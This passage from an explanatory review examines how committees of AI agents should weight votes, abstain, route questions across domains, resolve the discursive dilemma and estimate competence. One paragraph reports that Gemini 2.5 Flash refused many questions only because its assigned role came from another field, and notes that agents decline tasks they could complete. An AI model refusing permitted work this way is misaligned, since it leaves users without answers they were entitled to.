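3. When the right answer becomes known, multiply each awake predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that answer, and divide by the probability that the committee gave to it.
4. Leave the weights of the sleeping predictors unchanged.

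Suppose each of the five agents starts with a weight of 0.2 and only the medical and chemistry agents are awake for a question about a drug. The medical agent puts "yes" at 90% and the chemistry agent puts it at 60%, so the committee's probability of "yes" is 75%. If "yes" is right, the medical agent's weight rises to 0.2 × 0.9/0.75 = 0.24 and the chemistry agent's falls to 0.2 × 0.6/0.75 = 0.16. If "no" is right, their weights become 0.08 and 0.32. In both cases, the two weights add up to 0.4, as before, so the law, software and finance agents neither gain nor lose from a question they didn't answer.

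The algorithm limits how much worse the committee can do than any one predictor on the questions for which that predictor was awake. The measure is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Over those questions, the committee's total loss exceeds the predictor's by at most ln N, where N is the number of predictors. For five agents, the limit is 1.61 in total, or about 0.0016 per question if the predictor was awake for 1,000 medical questions. The guarantee holds for any set of questions and any choice of when each predictor is awake.

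The committee is compared with each awake predictor, so it can still do badly if all the awake predictors are poor. The algorithm also takes as given when each predictor wakes and sleeps. If the medical agent wakes for legal questions and answers them badly, it loses weight that it should keep for medicine. A designer can prevent this by treating "the medical agent on medicine" and "the medical agent on law" as two predictors with separate weights. But someone must then identify the field of each question, and the weights can't improve unless the right answers eventually become known.

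### A clinical panel with a neutral vote

Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, let specialists abstain in a committee called CAMP, which reads hospital notes and picks the patient's diagnoses from a list. An "attending physician" agent first accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis. It then recruits three specialists to suit the case, such as a neurologist, a vascular surgeon and an addiction specialist. Each specialist votes "keep", "refuse" or "neutral" on every candidate and gives a quotation from the notes, a confidence score and a reason. A specialist is meant to vote neutral when a question falls outside its field, such as when an addiction specialist is asked about a narrowed artery.

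Three rules then settle each diagnosis:

- If all the non-neutral votes agree and outnumber the neutral ones, the specialists' answer stands.
- If the non-neutral votes agree but don't outnumber the neutral ones, or if everyone is neutral, the attending physician's first judgment stands.
- If at least one specialist votes "keep" and another "refuse", the attending physician reads their arguments and decides.

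In one case, two specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis because the patient had no fever or abscess. The infectious disease specialist kept it because of redness and swelling. The attending physician sided with the minority, and the diagnosis was correct.

Under the second rule, if one specialist votes "keep" and two abstain because the matter is outside their fields, CAMP discards the only informed vote and uses the generalist's first impression. In the five-agent committee, the generalist would decide a medical question whenever the four agents from other fields correctly abstained. If the generalist were right 60% of the time, accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%. In CAMP itself, the loss of accuracy is probably much smaller, because the specialists and the attending physician are the same model with different instructions.

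Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 cases. Each case had 6 to 12 candidate diagnoses, of which one to three were correct. The table gives average F1 scores, out of 100.

| Model | CAMP | One agent, simple prompt | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.50 | 78.68 | 85.84 (majority vote) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.20 | 75.78 | 76.54 (one agent reasoning step by step) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.10 | 81.12 | 85.56 (a critic challenges the first answer) |
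| GPT-5.4 | 91.31 | 89.95 | none |

On Gemma, CAMP came third, also behind a method with fixed medical roles that scored 85.34. The paper's scores therefore contradict its claim that CAMP was in the top two on all four models. On GPT-5.4, CAMP was compared only with a single agent. On Llama, its advantage over majority voting was also small by a stricter measure: CAMP got the complete set of diagnoses right in 67.1% of cases and majority voting in 66.6%, while using about 40% as much text.

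These results don't show how much abstention contributed. Lu and colleagues say that neutral votes give more informative signals than a choice between "keep" and "refuse", but none of their experiments removes the neutral option alone. The majority-vote system also lacks the recruited specialists and the attending physician, so any of these differences could explain the gap between it and CAMP. Panel size was the only part they varied separately. On 200 cases, F1 rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, then fell to between 67.2 and 68.2 with four to seven.

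### Who decides which questions belong to whom?

A designer can fix the boundaries of each specialist's domain before any question arrives. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system where six AI reviewers with set responsibilities criticise a research paper and then vote on one another's comments. Each reviewer's vote has a role weight between 1.0 and 1.5, which is multiplied by 1.2 for academic roles or 0.9 for industry roles. The "academic expert" therefore has a final weight of 1.8 and the "industry manager" 0.9. Reviewers can't abstain, because not endorsing a comment counts as a vote of −1.

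Zhou and colleagues' weights almost never change which comments survive. Five reviewers vote on each comment, since its proposer doesn't, and with equal votes any three of them would prevail. With the weights, two reviewers can outvote the other three in only two cases: when the academic expert and the cross-domain researcher vote together on the strategic leader's comment, and when the academic expert and the strategic leader vote together on the cross-domain researcher's. The weighted scores also help to rank the surviving comments in the final report.

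Fixed domain boundaries work only if someone can tell which domain a question belongs to. A router, which may be a simple classifier or another language model, reads each question and picks an agent to answer it. In the five-agent committee, a router that always picks the right specialist gives 90% accuracy, and a wrong choice sends the question to an agent that is right 60% of the time. If the router is wrong with probability e, accuracy is 0.9 − 0.3e, which beats the 78.6% of an equal vote as long as e is below about 38%. If the specialists are right only 80% of the time in their own fields, that limit falls to about 24%.

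The designer can give the agent chosen by the router a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, rather than letting the chosen agent decide alone. The chosen agent then needs one other agent's vote to win. This lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when the router is right, but when the router is wrong, the real specialist and the other agents can sometimes correct the result.

| How often the router picks the wrong agent | Chosen agent decides alone | Chosen agent has weight 3 | Equal votes |
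|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 78.6% |
| 20% | 84.0% | 84.7% | 78.6% |
| 40% | 78.0% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 78.2% | 78.6% |

Giving the chosen specialist extra weight beats letting it decide alone when the router picks the wrong specialist more than 12% of the time, and it beats equal votes until the router is wrong 48% of the time. Outsiders' votes are therefore useful when the right specialist is uncertain, because they can offset the router's mistakes, even though they add nothing when the specialist is known.

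*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for routing to help. A routed committee's probabilities have lower error than those of its best single member if the "specialisation gain" plus the benefit of averaging different opinions exceeds the "routing regret". The specialisation gain is the improvement from using the best agent for each question instead of the best agent overall. The routing regret is the loss from giving influence to agents that are not the best for the question.

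In the running example, each agent is right 66% of the time overall and the right specialist is right 90% of the time, so always choosing the right specialist gains 24 percentage points of accuracy. The regret of a router that picks one agent is 30 points times its error rate. The router beats the best single agent as long as it is wrong less than 80% of the time, which is the error rate of a random choice among the five agents. Beating an equal vote is much harder, because the vote combines five opinions while the router uses only one.

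Discussion can route a question to particular agents even when the system has no router. Bause and colleagues found that the final answer behaves like a weighted average of the agents' first opinions, with weights that change from question to question. The weights often concentrate on one or a few agents, and they depend mainly on how confident each agent is compared with the others. This works when the more confident agents are also the more competent ones. If agents are overconfident when they are wrong, discussion can do worse than an average with fixed weights.

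### Do models know when to abstain?

The remaining option is to let each agent decide whether to vote. This could work better than any rule that assigns votes by field, because an outsider may know the answer to some questions in another field. Suppose each outsider is right on 60% of medical questions because it knows the answer to 20% and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. If the outsiders voted only when they knew the answer, an equal vote with the specialist would be right 93.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the specialist alone.

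The advantage disappears quickly if the outsiders also vote when they are guessing. If they vote on about 13% of the questions they can't answer, the committee is no better than the specialist alone. If they vote on half of those questions, its accuracy is 82.9%, and if they vote on all of them, it is back to 78.6%.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and decline a question it would have answered correctly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *AGENTABSTAIN*, using 263 pairs of tasks that require tools, such as booking travel or managing files. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in a single detail, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses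 scores zero.

None of the 17 models passed more than 59.5% of the pairs, each of which has one task to carry out and one to decline. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at declining than at carrying out tasks. Within a model, success at carrying out one task in a pair had a slightly negative correlation with success at declining the other, averaging −0.10.

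Models were best at noticing that they lacked a necessary tool, passing 67% of pairs on average, and worst with conflicting evidence, passing 28%. A specialist outside its field is in some ways like an agent without the right tool, so the 67% figure may be more relevant. The comparison is loose, though, because Liu and colleagues tested whether agents notice a flaw in a task, while such a specialist has to notice a gap in its own knowledge.

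An agent may also abstain for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In Basil and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused many questions only because its role came from the wrong field. Telling an agent that it is a lawyer and may abstain outside its field could therefore keep it from answering medical questions that it would have gotten right. A designer can check for this by having each agent answer the same test questions with and without the option to abstain, then measuring how often it was right on the questions it had declined.

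## How should a committee decide when one decision spans several domains?

Suppose a hospital should approve a patient-monitoring app only if it is secure, lawful and clinically safe. In the five-agent committee, the software agent is 90% accurate on security, the law agent on lawfulness and the medical agent on clinical safety. The other four agents are 60% accurate on each question.

If each finding goes to its specialist, and errors on different findings are independent, the committee gets all three right with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. If all five agents vote equally on each finding, the committee gets any one finding right 78.6% of the time and all three right only 48.6% of the time. Equal voting therefore lowers the chance of being right by 11 percentage points for one finding and 24 points for all three. Misleading documents could cause errors on several findings at once, in which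 case the specialists' chance of getting all three right would lie between 72.9% and 90%.

The committee could instead vote once, on whether to approve the app. Each agent then judges all three requirements itself and votes "approve" only if it thinks the app meets them all. When the app does meet them, the medical agent votes "approve" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4% and the chemistry agent with probability 0.6³ = 21.6%, so a good app rarely gets three votes.

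| Rule | Approves an app that meets all three requirements | Approves an app that fails one |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist decides each finding | 72.9% | 8.1% |
| Equal vote on each finding | 48.6% | 13.2% |
| Equal vote on the conclusion | 13.7% | 2.4% |

Voting on the conclusion produces few false approvals because it approves very little. It also hides each agent's reasons. When the medical agent votes "reject", it may be relying on its 90% accurate view of clinical safety or its 60% accurate view of the law, so the designer can't weight the two differently.

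A larger committee wouldn't necessarily help. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* considers members who are equally good at judging every requirement. With three requirements, each member must be right more than 79% of the time on each one before a majority will tend to recognise a good proposal. Below that level, a vote on the conclusion misses more good proposals as the committee grows, while separate votes on each requirement become more accurate.

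### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A committee can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose it should approve an app only if the app is both lawful and secure. If the app is unlawful but secure, and the committee finds it lawful but insecure, the committee correctly refuses it despite getting both findings wrong. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz distinguish such verdicts from those reached for the right reasons, and use the distinction to compare two procedures. In the premise-based procedure, members vote on each finding and the results determine the conclusion. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the conclusion.

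The premise-based procedure is more often right for the right reasons than the conclusion-based procedure. If a majority of members each judge every finding correctly, then every finding also has a correct majority, but the reverse doesn't hold. If only the verdict matters, the conclusion-based procedure can do better when there are few voters, they are not very competent, and few proposals deserve approval.

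The five-agent committee meets those conditions under equal votes. Suppose half of all apps meet each requirement, independently of the others, so one app in eight deserves approval. An equal vote on the conclusion is right 88.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for equal votes on the findings. Refusing every app would be right 87.5% of the time, so neither result is impressive. Letting each specialist decide its own finding gives the right verdict 93.2% of the time.

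The reasons matter if the hospital wants to tell the developer what to fix, or to reuse the finding on security in a later decision. Separate findings also let people challenge a decision by challenging its grounds, an advantage Bovens and Rabinowicz mention for democratic bodies. *DiscernBench* (2026) recommends evaluating how AI committees pass on, suppress or unequally weight intermediate judgments, as well as their final answers.

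The better procedure can also depend on how bad false approvals are relative to false refusals. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, study conclusions that need two findings, with independent and equally competent voters. If the two errors are equally bad, or false refusals are worse, voting on each finding is better than voting on the conclusion. If false approvals are worse, the answer depends on competence. With three voters, voting on the findings is better when each voter's probability of being right exceeds the share of the total weight given to false approvals. If a false approval is four times as bad as a false refusal, that share is 0.8, so voters who are right 75% of the time should vote on the conclusion.

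The case for voting on the conclusion is much weaker when specialists can decide the findings. If apps that meet every requirement and apps that fail exactly one are equally common, the five-agent committee does better with an equal vote on the conclusion than with specialists deciding the findings only if a false approval is more than ten times as bad as a false refusal.

### The discursive dilemma

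Majority votes on the findings and on the conclusion can contradict each other even if every member's own views are consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In their courtroom example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract, and the third accepts only the breach. Each point passes by two to one, but the judges also vote two to one that the defendant is not liable, because only one of them accepts both points.

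With three findings, the majority can accept every one of them while all the members reject the conclusion:

| | Secure? | Lawful? | Clinically safe? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Law agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medical agent | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Here the committee can use the agents' competences to decide which vote to trust. Each specialist accepts the finding in its own field, and the other two agents split on it, so their votes cancel. If each finding was 50% likely to be true beforehand, it is now 90% likely, and there is a 72.9% chance that all three are true. The committee should approve the app unless a false approval is much worse than a false rejection, even though all three agents would vote to reject it.

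Now suppose that each specialist objects in its own field and accepts the other two findings. The totals in the bottom row stay the same, but each finding has one "no" vote from a 90% accurate agent and two "yes" votes from 60% accurate agents. Each finding is then 20% likely to be true, and there is a 0.8% chance that all three are true. Equal votes on the findings would still approve the app. The premise-based procedure removes the contradiction, but its accuracy depends on who votes on each premise.

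List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No rule that meets three conditions can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on propositions linked in this way. The conditions are that the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, treats all members alike (anonymity), and treats all propositions alike, deciding each one only from the votes on it (systematicity).

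Competence weights break anonymity. List notes that if a group gives up anonymity but keeps the other conditions, the only remaining rule is to let one fixed member decide everything. Weights that are the same for every proposition can therefore still produce contradictions, unless one agent's vote always decides the outcome. List proposes giving up systematicity too, in a "distributed premise-based procedure" where specialists vote only on the premise in their field and the group derives the conclusion from the results.

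Splitting up the work makes the majority vote on each premise less reliable, because fewer members vote on it. List calculates how much specialisation must improve members' accuracy to compensate. If 51 members who are each right 60% of the time divide into three groups of 17, each member's accuracy must rise above 66.8%. If they start at 75%, it must rise above 87.8%. For the five-agent committee, the threshold is the 72.6% given earlier.

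The result can also depend on which propositions the designer chooses as premises, an instability that Bovens and Rabinowicz describe in general terms. Suppose an app is lawful if patients have consented or if a statutory exemption applies. One agent thinks only that patients have consented, another thinks only that the exemption applies, and a third thinks neither is true. In a direct vote, the committee would find the app lawful by two to one. If it voted on each ground separately, it would reject both by two to one and conclude that the app is unlawful. Anyone who knows how the agents will vote could choose premises that produce a preferred outcome, so the designer should fix the premises beforehand.

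Numerical estimates raise the same difficulty. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026), which mentions AI agents as one application, gives the example of three economists who estimate output per worker, the number of workers and total output. The median estimates are €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion. A premise-based rule takes the medians of the first two quantities and calculates the total from them. This works best when some quantities are clearly more basic than others. In a system such as the climate, where many variables affect one another, it may be unclear which ones to treat as basic.

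Other ways out of the dilemma also have drawbacks. List and Pettit suggest discussion that brings members' views closer together, but a committee can't count on agreement. The committee could instead require a larger majority. If it votes on three findings and a conclusion, it can prevent contradictions by accepting a proposition only if more than three quarters of the members support it. In a committee of five, each proposition would then need four votes, so some questions could remain unsettled.

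### When two experts' rulings imply something both reject

Giving each specialist the final say in its field can make the committee accept a conclusion that every member rejects. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, call this a paradox of expert rights. An expert right is the power to settle the committee's judgment on a proposition.

Suppose the software agent has the final say on whether an app sends patient data abroad, and the law agent has the final say on whether the app is unlawful if it does.

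| | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent | True | False | False |
| Law agent | False | True | False |
| Ruling by the agent in charge | True | True | – |

The software agent thinks that the app sends data abroad but that this is lawful. The law agent thinks that sending data abroad would be unlawful but that the app doesn't do it. Each agent's views are consistent, and both agents think the app doesn't break the law. But the software agent's ruling on what the app does and the law agent's ruling on what is lawful together imply that it does. The committee must overrule one of the experts or accept a conclusion that no member believes.

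Dietrich and List show that this conflict is general. They call an agenda (the set of propositions to be judged) connected if any two propositions on it constrain each other once the committee fixes its judgments on some of the others. On a connected agenda, no rule can give two members expert rights, adopt every unanimous judgment, and always produce consistent judgments. Replacing each expert with a panel doesn't help, because the result also holds for two separate groups that each have the final say whenever their members agree.

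On questions of fact, the committee should prefer whichever principle leads to more accurate answers. Dietrich and List leave open which principle that is, because it depends on the members' competence and on how independent their errors are. We can calculate the answer for the five-agent committee if we assume that p and "if p, then q" are independent, that each had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, and that the app is unlawful only if both are true.

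With just the two agents in the table, each ruling has a 90% agent for it and a 60% agent against it, so it is 85.7% likely to be right. Both rulings are right with probability 73.5%, so the committee should accept q even though its members unanimously reject it. If the other three agents also reject both p and the conditional, each ruling is still 64% likely to be right, but the probability that both are right falls to 41%. The committee should then reject q. Expert rights fail in this case because two rulings can each be probable without being probable together.

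The committee has several ways to avoid the conflict:

- **Overrule unanimity.** This keeps the experts' rulings intact, but the committee will sometimes accept a conclusion that the agents' combined evidence makes improbable, as in the five-agent case.
- **Have an agent defer.** If the law agent accepts the software agent's view of p, it must also accept q, so the agents no longer reject q unanimously. It is enough for one agent to defer to all the experts, but the committee loses that agent's own evidence on those questions.
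- **Have an agent abstain outside its field.** One such agent is again enough, provided that the experts' rulings can't contradict each other directly. The committee may then be unable to settle every question.
- **Separate the domains.** Experts can keep their rights if none of their questions constrain one another, but decisions that need several specialists rarely divide so neatly.
- **Make the rights conditional.** An expert's ruling could lapse when it conflicts with a unanimous judgment. The designer then has to decide which expert gives way, and a correct expert can lose its say exactly when the others are mistaken.

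For factual questions, the committee could also ask every agent for the probability of each premise and calculate the probability of the conclusion from those. If the probabilities are well calibrated, that would distinguish the 73.5% case from the 41% case.

### What a specialist's veto changes

A veto lets a specialist block a finding but not force the committee to accept it. Suppose all five agents have equal votes, and a finding passes only if a majority and the specialist in its domain agree. The specialist can stop the others from declaring an unsafe app safe, but it can't clear a safe app if at least three of the others object.

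| Rule for each finding | Approves an app that meets all three requirements | Approves an app that fails one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal vote | 48.6% | 13.2% |
| Equal vote with a specialist's veto | 40.3% | 2.9% |
| Specialist decides alone | 72.9% | 8.1% |
| Any agent can veto any finding | 0.2% | Below 0.01% |

Adding the vetoes to an equal vote cuts false approvals from 13.2% to 2.9% but raises false refusals from 51.4% to 59.7%. This is worthwhile if unsafe or unlawful apps do serious harm. An equal vote with vetoes also produces fewer false approvals than letting the specialists decide alone, but it blocks many more good apps. If good apps and apps with one defect are equally common, it is better than the specialists alone only when a false approval is more than six times as bad as a false refusal.

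Each specialist's veto needs to be limited to its own field. If every agent can veto every finding, a good app survives only if none of the five agents makes a mistake on any of the three requirements, and the committee rejects almost every app. Even when vetoes are limited this way, good apps are rejected more often as the number of requirements grows. With seven requirements, each judged by a specialist that is right 90% of the time, more than half of all good apps are rejected.

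Making specialists more cautious may be a better safeguard than adding vetoes to a general vote. Suppose each of the three specialists detects 98% of failures in its field but also flags 18% of acceptable apps. If each alone decides the finding in its field, the committee approves 55.1% of good apps and 1.3% of apps with one defect. Both rates are better than under an equal vote with vetoes. Requiring more approvals from the whole committee, as in the thresholds Li and Hai measured, would also reduce false approvals, but the extra votes could come from agents that know little about the field.

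Limiting experts' rights to vetoes doesn't remove the paradox if the committee must judge every proposition true or false, because blocking a proposition then amounts to accepting its opposite. If the committee may leave a finding open, it can avoid the contradiction but needs a default decision. For the hospital, the natural default is to refuse the app until somebody settles the finding.

### Trade-offs between values and parties

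Deciding whether an app is clinically safe can require value judgments as well as medical knowledge. The medical agent can estimate that the app will miss 1% of emergencies and detect others sooner than nurses would. But the agent's medical accuracy doesn't show how much risk is acceptable in return for faster care, or how to balance patients' privacy against the hospital's costs.

Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds rule apply only when a right answer exists independently of the votes. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that in some settings the right decision is whichever one a legitimate procedure produces. There is then no competence to measure, and an agent's record on factual questions is no reason to give its vote more weight. A committee can therefore split the decision, with specialists estimating the risks and benefits and the affected parties or their representatives deciding which trade-off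 to accept.

The argument for equal votes on such questions is that they are impartial. List and Pettit defend anonymity, the condition that the outcome doesn't depend on who holds which view, as even-handed treatment of members. If patients, nurses and the hospital each have a legitimate claim to influence the decision, a designer who gives one of them more weight needs a reason that the others could accept. Equal votes also make it harder for the designer to use the weights to favor a preferred outcome.

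The claim to an equal vote belongs to the parties the agents represent, and the agents don't acquire it merely by taking part. If three agents represent the hospital and one represents the patients, counting every agent equally gives the hospital three times as many votes as the patients. The designer would need to give each party one vote, however many agents act for it, and would still have to decide which groups count as parties. Patients might reasonably ask whether they should have one vote together or one for each group with different needs.

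Another objection is that equal votes ignore how much each party stands to gain or lose. Two parties that would save a little money could outvote one that faces serious harm. Weighting votes by each party's stake would address this but give parties a reason to exaggerate. A protected right may be a better remedy for the most serious harms. For example, patients could keep the final say over the use of their own data.

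Rights over a person's private sphere, which Dietrich and List call liberal rights, can conflict with unanimity in the same way as expert rights, and their theorem covers both kinds. A group can choose between expert rights and unanimity by using its members' competence to judge which leads to more accurate answers. For liberal rights, the choice depends on how much the group values individual liberty compared with democratic decision-making.

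Some people also think that value questions do have better and worse answers. Bovens and Rabinowicz observe that voters on the losing side often accept a procedure as legitimate but still believe that the group chose wrongly by its own common goals. If those voters can be right, some voters may judge value questions better than others. A designer would still have no answer key for measuring that ability, so this view gives little practical guidance on weights.

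When the parties have to agree on a number, equal votes work better with a median than with an average. Suppose five parties would accept missed-emergency rates of at most 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The median is 1%, while the average is 2.9%. The last party could raise the average by claiming to accept 20%, but this wouldn't move the median. In their 2026 paper, Dietrich and List point out that a majority considers the median not too high and a majority considers it not too low. When several quantities are linked, their separate medians can still contradict one another.

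All of this assumes that agents keep representing their parties. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) tested agents with three different roles in decisions about healthcare operations. The role descriptions stayed the same in every round. Before discussion, all 12 measures of the difference between roles were clearly positive. After the agents exchanged arguments, only one remained clearly positive, eight were indistinguishable from zero and three had reversed.

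Discussion may also help least with decisions that involve the strongest conflicts of values. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five agents discussed 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The quality of the discussion process matched human levels, but the groups' collective reasoning improved only slightly, and mainly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. A designer who wants each party to have an equal say should therefore record the agents' votes before they talk, and ask the parties to approve any later change to those votes.

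## How can an agent's competence be measured well enough to set its weight?

The log-odds rule needs each agent's competence in the field of the question. A designer can estimate this by testing the agents on questions with known answers, by asking each agent how confident it is, or, if nobody knows the answers, by looking at how often the agents agree. Test results are the most direct evidence, but someone has to supply the answers, and the result is only an average over a domain. Stated confidence can vary from question to question, but it may not match how often the agent is right. Agreement is very easy to collect, but it misleads when agents make the same mistakes.

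### How many test questions does a weight need?

Suppose an agent answers 16 of 20 medical test questions correctly. Its estimated competence is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089, so a rough 95% range runs from 0.63 to 0.98, which gives log-odds weights from 0.5 to 3.7. The Wilson interval, which suits short records better, runs from 0.58 to 0.92 and gives weights from 0.3 to 2.4. If the agent answers 320 of 400 questions correctly, the rough 95% range narrows to 0.76–0.84, and the weight lies between 1.2 and 1.7.

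The standard error of the weight is about 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of test questions and p is the agent's accuracy. It grows as p approaches 1, so the best agents have the least certain weights. To reduce the error to 0.2, a designer needs about 100 questions for an agent that is right 60% of the time and about 280 for one that is right 90% of the time.

An uncertain weight may still produce good decisions, because the exact weight matters only when it changes which side wins. Suppose the designer knows that the four outsiders in the five-agent committee are right 60% of the time on medicine, and tests only the medical agent, on 20 questions. The medical agent has an 87% chance of getting at least 17 right, in which case the rule correctly lets it decide alone. If it gets 14 to 16 right, it needs one other agent to agree with it, which lowers the committee's accuracy by one percentage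 point. On average, the committee is right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% if the designer knew every agent's competence.

The greater danger is that a weak agent does well on the test by luck. If the designer tests all five agents on ten medical questions, the medical agent is the only top scorer about 76% of the time. With five questions, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the other four agents answers them all correctly.

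### Perfect records and smoothing

An agent with a perfect record has an estimated competence of 1, so its weight, ln(1/0), is infinite. An outsider that got its first five answers right by luck could overrule any number of agents with imperfect records. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record. An agent with k right answers out of n then has an estimated competence of (k+1)/(n+2) and a weight of ln((k+1)/(n−k+1)).

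| Record | Raw weight | Smoothed competence | Smoothed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions yet | undefined | 50% | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 95.5% | 3.04 |
| 16 of 20 | 1.39 | 77.3% | 1.22 |
| 320 of 400 | 1.39 | 79.9% | 1.38 |

The correction has a strong effect on short records and almost none on long ones. It also gives an untested agent no vote.

Berend and Kontorovich derive a more general version from Bayes' rule. If the designer's prior belief about competence is a beta distribution, the best weight is ln((α+k)/(β+n−k)), where α and β act like counts of earlier right and wrong answers. Setting both to 1 treats every competence from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test and gives the correction above.

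A designer often knows more than that. If outsiders are usually right about 60% of the time, the designer could set α = 6 and β = 4 for them. An outsider that gets five out of five right then has a weight of 1.01 instead of 1.79, and one that gets three out of five right has a weight of 0.405, which is what an agent with 60% accuracy should have. The choice of α and β matters most when the record is short, and a designer who is wrong about the outsiders will take longer to find out.

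### What can be proved about estimated weights?

Berend and Kontorovich prove that no voting rule is best for every possible set of unknown competences. For example, no rule can beat always following agent 1 if agent 1 is far better than the rest. They therefore study several rules separately.

Their "plug-in" rule puts the raw share of right answers into the log-odds formula. They also give a formula for how many test questions are enough to bring every weight close to its true value. By that formula, about 5,400 medical questions would bring all five weights in the running example within 0.5 of the truth with 95% probability. That figure is very cautious, since fewer than 200 would probably be enough, based on the standard error given earlier.

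The bounded alternative is the p − ½ rule, which weights each agent by its share of right answers minus ½. Berend and Kontorovich prove an upper limit on the committee's error rate under this rule that holds even if each agent has answered only one test question. However, the limit is useful only for large committees. For the five-agent committee, it is 94%.

Their simulations are more informative about small committees. They gave five simulated experts equally long tests and ran 100,000 trials. In the first experiment, they chose the competences that made bounded weights lose the most accuracy compared with optimal weights. Plug-in weights did worse than bounded ones on very short tests but better from about 13 questions per expert. In the second, they drew competences at random between 0 and 100%, and plug-in weights needed about 60 questions per expert to overtake bounded ones. Smoothed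 weights beat both on the shortest tests in the first experiment and throughout the second, where their prior matched the distribution of competences.

Capping the weights protects the committee from a misleading record. Suppose no agent can have more than three times the weight of each of the others. If the medical agent really is right 90% of the time, the cap lowers the committee's accuracy by one percentage point. If its record was luck and it is right only 60% of the time, like the others, the cap raises the committee's accuracy from 60% to 63.6%. The cap is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the medical agent is no better than the others is more than about 22%.

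*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* makes a similar case for elections, with weights that run from 1 to a fixed maximum and include a random measurement error. If the range of weights is wide enough compared with the error, a very large electorate will almost surely choose correctly, even if most voters do worse than chance, as long as some do better. The theorem gives no figure for a committee of five.

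### Why separate domains leave less evidence

With five agents and five fields, the designer must estimate 25 competences. If there are 100 test questions, each agent answers 100 overall but only 20 in each field. The designer can't set the weights from overall records instead, because all five agents have the same overall accuracy.

The designer can get more from the same test by assuming that the agents resemble one another. She can then estimate one competence for all agents inside their own fields, from 5 × 20 = 100 answers, and one for all agents outside their fields, from 400. This leaves two weights to estimate instead of 25. But pooling the answers would hide a chemistry agent that is unusually good at questions about drugs, or a "specialist" that is no better in its own field. As a compromise, the designer can use the pooled rates to choose α and β, then adjust each agent's weight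 as its own answers accumulate.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which several language models rate texts on qualities such as coherence and relevance. A model that rates coherence well may rate relevance badly, so each model needs a separate reliability estimate for each quality. AGORA also estimates how the qualities are related, so that ratings of a text's coherence provide some evidence about its relevance when there are few texts.

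Ahn's analysis also shows when estimated weights are worth using. Equal weighting loses a fixed amount of accuracy, Δ, because it ignores the differences between raters. Estimated weights lose about κ/N, where N is the number of items and κ reflects how hard the model's parameters are to estimate. Estimated weights are therefore more accurate once N exceeds κ/Δ. The more the raters differ, the larger Δ is and the fewer items the designer needs. If the agents in a committee have similar competence, the designer may not have enough items to reach this threshold, and equal votes would lose little accuracy.

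### Confidence on the question at hand

A weight based on an agent's track record is the same for every question in a domain, but the agent may find some questions easier than others. Suppose the medical agent is right 99% of the time on half of all medical questions and 81% of the time on the other half. If its confidence reflects the difference, its weight should be 4.60 on the easier questions and 1.45 on the harder ones. Four outsiders who agree on a different answer have a combined weight of 1.62, so they should overrule it on the harder questions. Adjusting the weight this way raises the committee's accuracy only from 90% to 90.2%, but confidence helps much more if outsiders can tell which questions they know the answer to.

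All of this depends on calibration, which researchers usually measure with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An agent that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has an ECE of 30 percentage points.

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, corrects confidence while the agents are in use. The method needs the agents' answers, their stated confidence and, later, whether each answer was right. It works as follows:

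1. Divide the confidence scale into three equal bands, and keep separate figures for each agent in each band.
2. Keep running averages of the agent's stated confidence and of its share of right answers, with each new answer counting for 4% of the average.
3. Divide the share of right answers by the average confidence to get a correction factor. An agent that is right 60% of the time when it claims 90% has a factor of 0.67.
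4. If the agent has few answers in a band, blend that band's factor with the agent's factor across all bands.
5. Multiply the next stated confidence by the factor, so that 90% becomes 60%.

The averages must change at the same rate after right and wrong answers. Armstrong proves that counting failures double, as a designer might do to punish them, biases the estimate. The estimate for an agent that is right 80% of the time would settle at about 67%.

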